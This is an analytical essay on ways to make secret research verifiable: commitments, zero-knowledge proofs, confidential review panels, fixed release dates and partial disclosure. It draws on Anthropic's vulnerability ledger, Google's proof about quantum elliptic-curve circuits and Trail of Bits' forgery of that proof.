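On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, and Anthropic knew of 629 repaired flaws. It did not state how many entries it had opened. Its dashboard listed public advisories for about 98 separate findings, but this is only a minimum, because an opened entry may have no advisory. Garrity found a higher minimum in September, when he counted 202 repaired flaws in the ledger across 113 software projects. The ledger names a project only when Anthropic opens the entry, so all 202 were presumably open by then. Opened entries would therefore make up at least 2.7 per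 cent of the November total, and the true share may be a good deal higher.

Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws when the ledger showed 202. Part of the gap may be innocent, because Anthropic usually waited 45 days after a repair before publishing full details, to give users time to install it. Garrity also suspected careless record-keeping, since Anthropic's separate lists of advisories didn't match each other either.

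In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic refused to release details and just told people "trust us". The opened entries partly address his complaint, because each file includes steps for reproducing the flaw, which programmers can use to test whether it is real. The thousands of closed entries show only that Anthropic had some file for each.

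### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It is traditionally illustrated with a cave that has a ring-shaped passage and a locked door at the far end. A woman claims to know the password for the door. She enters by the left or right branch while the checker waits outside, unable to see which one she takes. The checker then shouts which branch she must come back through. She can always obey if she knows the password, going through the door if necessary, but otherwise she can obey only when she is already on the correct side.

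A bluffer survives one round half the time and 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The checker becomes almost certain that the woman knows the password but has no idea what it is. *Elliptic Curve Based Zero Knowledge Proofs and Their Applicability* (2011) gives the usual requirements for such a proof. The proof must be complete, meaning an honest prover succeeds, and sound, meaning a bluffer almost always fails.

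In March 2026, researchers at Google and three other institutions used this technique for a real secret. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated what a future quantum computer would need to break secp256k1, the curve that protects bitcoin. One of their designs needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take most of the time. The earlier design with the fewest gates needed about 200 million, and roughly twice as many qubits as the new one. The researchers thought publishing the new circuits, the exact sequences of operations, would help attackers, so they published a proof about them instead.

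The proof covers less than the headline estimate. It shows that the researchers have a circuit with a particular hash, that the circuit uses at most 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates and 17 million operations in total, and that it correctly added points on secp256k1 in all 9,024 tests. A second proof covers a circuit with more qubits and fewer gates. Adding points is only one step of an attack, though it requires by far the most computing resources.

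To make the proof, the researchers wrote a program that hashes the secret circuit, simulates it on 9,024 tests and counts its operations. They ran the program inside software that produces a short certificate showing that the program ran correctly, which anybody can check without seeing the circuit. The program generates the tests from the circuit, so the researchers couldn't choose easy ones, and any change to the circuit would change the tests. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs would have a probability of about $2^{-130}$ of passing every test. The attack still works if the circuit is wrong on a few inputs.

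Getting from this circuit to the cost of a whole attack takes some public arithmetic. The standard method repeats the addition 28 times, and each repetition also looks up values in a table, at a cost of $3 \times 2^{16}$ gates:

$$28 \times (2{,}700{,}000 + 3 \times 2^{16}) \approx 81 \text{ million}$$

The table adds 16 qubits, for a total of 1,191. Both figures are within the limits the researchers announced. They also claim that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a key in about nine minutes, but this depends on assumptions about future hardware that the proof does not test.

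### A forged proof and a published copy

On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits announced that it had beaten Google's result. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presents a valid certificate for a quantum circuit that doesn't exist, with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. The company had found bugs in Google's checking program. It labelled its Toffoli gates with unexpected code numbers, so the program carried them out without counting them. The program also never checked that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits, and the company used this to make gates wipe qubits clean, which the rules of quantum computing forbid.

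The mathematics behind the certificate correctly proved that Google's program had accepted a circuit, but bugs in the program let it accept circuits it should have rejected. Google fixed the bugs, and the forgery did not cast doubt on its scientific claims. Still, before 17 April, most outsiders who accepted the proof were trusting that somebody competent had read the program. Trail of Bits could examine the program so closely only because Google had published it.

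Other proof systems have had similar trouble. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* reports that in March the security firm OtterSec disclosed nearly the same mistake in six of them. Each let a prover see the checker's question before settling on part of the answer, as if the woman in the cave could hear the shout before choosing a branch. Google's certificate also relies on a pairing-type elliptic curve, and Babbush and colleagues noted the irony that a quantum computer could forge the certificate. The Ethereum Foundation's warning in December about ordinary computers and a curve of that type suggests a new certificate of this kind would deserve less trust than one from March.

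Better evidence for Google's claim arrived in June, when *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) provided full designs and code for circuits that need about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. These designs show that circuits about as good as Google's are possible, though they don't prove that Google's exist. Google's secrecy had kept the method from the public for less than three months. In July a preprint from four Chinese institutions described a design with only 835 logical qubits, although it needed many more gates.

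### Confidential review

A laboratory can show the complete work to experts who promise not to reveal it, and outsiders hear only the verdict. These experts can judge matters that no program can, such as whether a result is important and whether releasing it would do harm. The value of their verdict depends heavily on who chose them and what they are allowed to say.

Suppose an expert endorses good work with a probability of 0.9 and bad work with a probability of 0.2. If the laboratory names one expert in advance and must report the outcome, an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If the laboratory instead quietly asks five such experts, who judge independently, and announces only that "an outside expert" has endorsed the work, outsiders cannot tell how many were asked. At least one of the five would endorse bad work 67 per cent of the time, and the likelihood ratio would fall to about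 1.5.

A laboratory can avoid this suspicion by naming its reviewers before they see anything or, better still, by letting somebody else choose them. A scientific academy could appoint the panel, or the laboratory and its critics could each strike names from a list until a few remained. The laboratory needs some right to object, since a reviewer might work for a competitor, but it should have to object publicly.

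The software flaws found by Anthropic's models give a rough idea of how much the choice of reviewer might matter. Anthropic hired six security firms to check the findings. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2 per cent as real. In the 1,868 cases where Anthropic could compare severity ratings, the firms' ratings matched Claude's exactly 88 per cent of the time. The programmers who maintain the software, whom Anthropic didn't hire, gave lower ratings than Claude. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

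This comparison is not a fair test of the firms, because the two sets of findings differ and maintainers often apply special rules to their own projects. But an outsider who had heard only from reviewers under contract to Anthropic would have thought more highly of the findings than one who had also asked the maintainers.

What a review establishes also depends on the question reviewers are asked. Anthropic's figure of 94.2 per cent includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, because the firms were judging whether each flaw was real, not whether it was new or worth fixing. A panel reviewing a secret result should therefore say separately whether the result exists, whether it is correct, how much it matters and whether publishing it would be dangerous. The panel could publish its votes on each question, for example that all five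 members think a proof is correct but only two think publishing it would be dangerous.

Reviewers also need permission to disagree in public. If their contracts let them speak only with the laboratory's approval, outsiders can't tell whether a silent reviewer is satisfied or has been forbidden to speak. If every reviewer may publish a dissent that leaves out technical details, the absence of one becomes good evidence that the reviewers are satisfied, for the same reason that Grossman's buyers could draw conclusions from a blank box. The laboratory would still have to check each dissent for technical details before publication. It should be allowed to remove only those details, and the reviewer should be free to say that it had removed some.

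Auditors of AI companies often can't run the companies' tests themselves, which is a more basic problem than lacking the right to dissent. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the best test results Anthropic reported for those models. Some depend on internal testing tools, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The analysis finds similar practices across the industry and credits Anthropic with giving more information about model comparisons than OpenAI or Google. A reviewer who can read a company's account of a test but can't run the test can check little beyond whether the account is consistent.

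Every additional reviewer makes a leak more likely. If each has a 2 per cent chance of letting the secret out, a panel of five has nearly a 10 per cent chance of a leak. For a dangerous result, the laboratory may reasonably want two reviewers instead of five, though the members of a smaller panel are more likely to share a blind spot.

Reviewers also have more reason to be careful if the work they review will later be published than if it will stay secret permanently. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice papers in November knew that the papers were about to appear and that any colleague could then spot a blunder in their assessment.

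### Release on a fixed date

A laboratory can promise to publish everything on a set date. Until then, outsiders learn little except that the laboratory is willing to risk embarrassment. Once it publishes, they can check the whole claim. If the laboratory also publishes a cryptographic commitment to its result at the start, it can't improve a weak result during the delay and then pretend it had the improved version all along.

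Security researchers have long reported software flaws privately to the software's maker and waited for a repair before publishing. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will aim to publish details of serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, and of other flaws after 45 days, starting with those it reports in January 2027. The limit for earlier reports is 90 days. In every case, the company may publish sooner if a repair appears, grant extensions, or change a deadline in "extenuating circumstances".

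Deadlines with this many exceptions are hard to enforce. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by 22 May, according to its dashboard, as quoted the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) counted ten findings in early June that were past the 90-day limit and still undisclosed, and another 168 that would reach it within a month. Anthropic did not update the ledger again until late August. It may have had good reasons for each delay, such as maintainers who needed more time, but the ledger did not show them.

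A laboratory can make its promise to publish harder to break by giving up control of the release. It could leave a sealed copy with a university library or a law firm, with instructions to publish on the promised date unless a panel outside the laboratory's control agrees to a delay. The custodian would be a target for thieves, so this suits moderately dangerous material better than the most dangerous.

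Some results have no natural publication date. Replacing elliptic curves worldwide will take years, whereas a software company can repair a flaw in weeks. Babbush and colleagues point out that researchers often delay publication for longer when a flaw is hard to fix, and they count the vulnerability of elliptic curves to quantum attacks among such flaws. A laboratory with such a result could instead promise to publish after a particular event, such as when the main web browsers stop accepting the weak curve. Outsiders could at least see whether the event had happened.

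### Partial disclosure

A laboratory can also describe the scope of a result and keep the method secret, as Buterin asked the AI companies to do in December. Google's paper states which curve is at risk, how large a computer the attack needs and roughly how long it would take. Babbush and colleagues thought withholding these figures would be dangerous too, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs will put off preparing for it.

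They also listed things their attack does not threaten. Bitcoin mining, for example, is safe from the quantum attack that many people fear. They worried that vague or unsupported estimates could cause a panic that would itself do damage, and Bitcoin's fall in December suggests they were right to worry. A laboratory can usually say what is safe without helping an attacker much, although a long enough list of safe systems would eventually reveal which one is unsafe.

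Readers can't verify a description of a secret result's scope unless the laboratory adds a proof or a review. Still, a precise claim such as "our attack needs 1,200 qubits" is easier to prove wrong than "we have found something important", and a bluffer takes a bigger risk by making it. Google's paper was unusual because it combined a precise description, a commitment to the circuits and a zero-knowledge proof.

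Precise descriptions also help people who want to reproduce the secret research. Babbush and colleagues admitted that their proof revealed two features of their method, but argued that all recent work shared them. Schrottenloher used the paper's account of the attack's overall structure and had its figures to aim for. Trail of Bits, whose researcher was not an expert in quantum computing, worked out from published papers which obstacle Google had probably overcome. Previous circuits of the most likely type needed 512 extra qubits to keep one calculation reversible, and Google's total was too low to include them.

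Specialists disagree about how much to disclose. Babbush and colleagues mention that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, had recently gone back and forth between recommending complete secrecy and complete openness. Schrottenloher published everything so that others could reproduce his results. No quantum computer is yet large enough to run either design, so nobody yet knows whether Google's caution or his openness was the better policy.

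### What each method can establish

| Method | Existence | Correctness | Importance | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge problems | Yes, if nobody could solve them otherwise | For problems of the kind set | If those problems matter | Rarely |
| Commitment | Only that some file existed by a date | Only after opening | Only after opening | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | For the exact property proved | If that property matters | No |
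| Confidential review | Yes | As far as the reviewers can judge | As far as the reviewers can judge | An informed opinion |
| Fixed release date | On the date | On the date or later | On the date or later | Too late to prevent harm |
| Partial disclosure | No | No | How much the result would matter if true | What kind of harm to expect |

Danger is the hardest thing to establish, because even reviewers with no reason to exaggerate can only predict it. The other columns are easier to fill in for a circuit, a software flaw or a theorem than for the kind of research MIRI kept secret.

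Much conceptual research consists of new ways to think about a problem, and it may have no output that a stranger could test. Nobody can set a challenge, because there is no agreed list of right answers. A zero-knowledge proof would need a program that decides whether, for example, a definition of agency is a good one, and no program can do that. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on claims that an AI system is safe, secure, fair or protective of privacy, where an auditor at least has a system to examine.

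A cryptographic commitment would work, but revealing its contents might establish only who had the idea first, just as publishing Yudkowsky's decision theory did not settle whether it was right. Confidential review may not settle whether research is right either. Open Philanthropy's advisers formed very different opinions of MIRI's published papers, so a panel reading secret ones would probably disagree too. If the panel did reach a verdict, outsiders couldn't tell whether it resulted from the research or the choice of reviewers.

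A group with secret research can still let outsiders check parts of it. It could number its private notes and let a reviewer choose 20 out of 400 at random, which would prevent it from showing only its best work. If 15 of the 20 were confused or trivial, most of the rest probably would be too. The group could also look for a consequence definite enough to test, such as MIRI's solution to the tiling agents problem, whose proof a mathematician could have checked in private. A correct proof would have been the first part of the secret programme that an outsider had tested, though it would not have shown that the ideas behind it would make AI safe.
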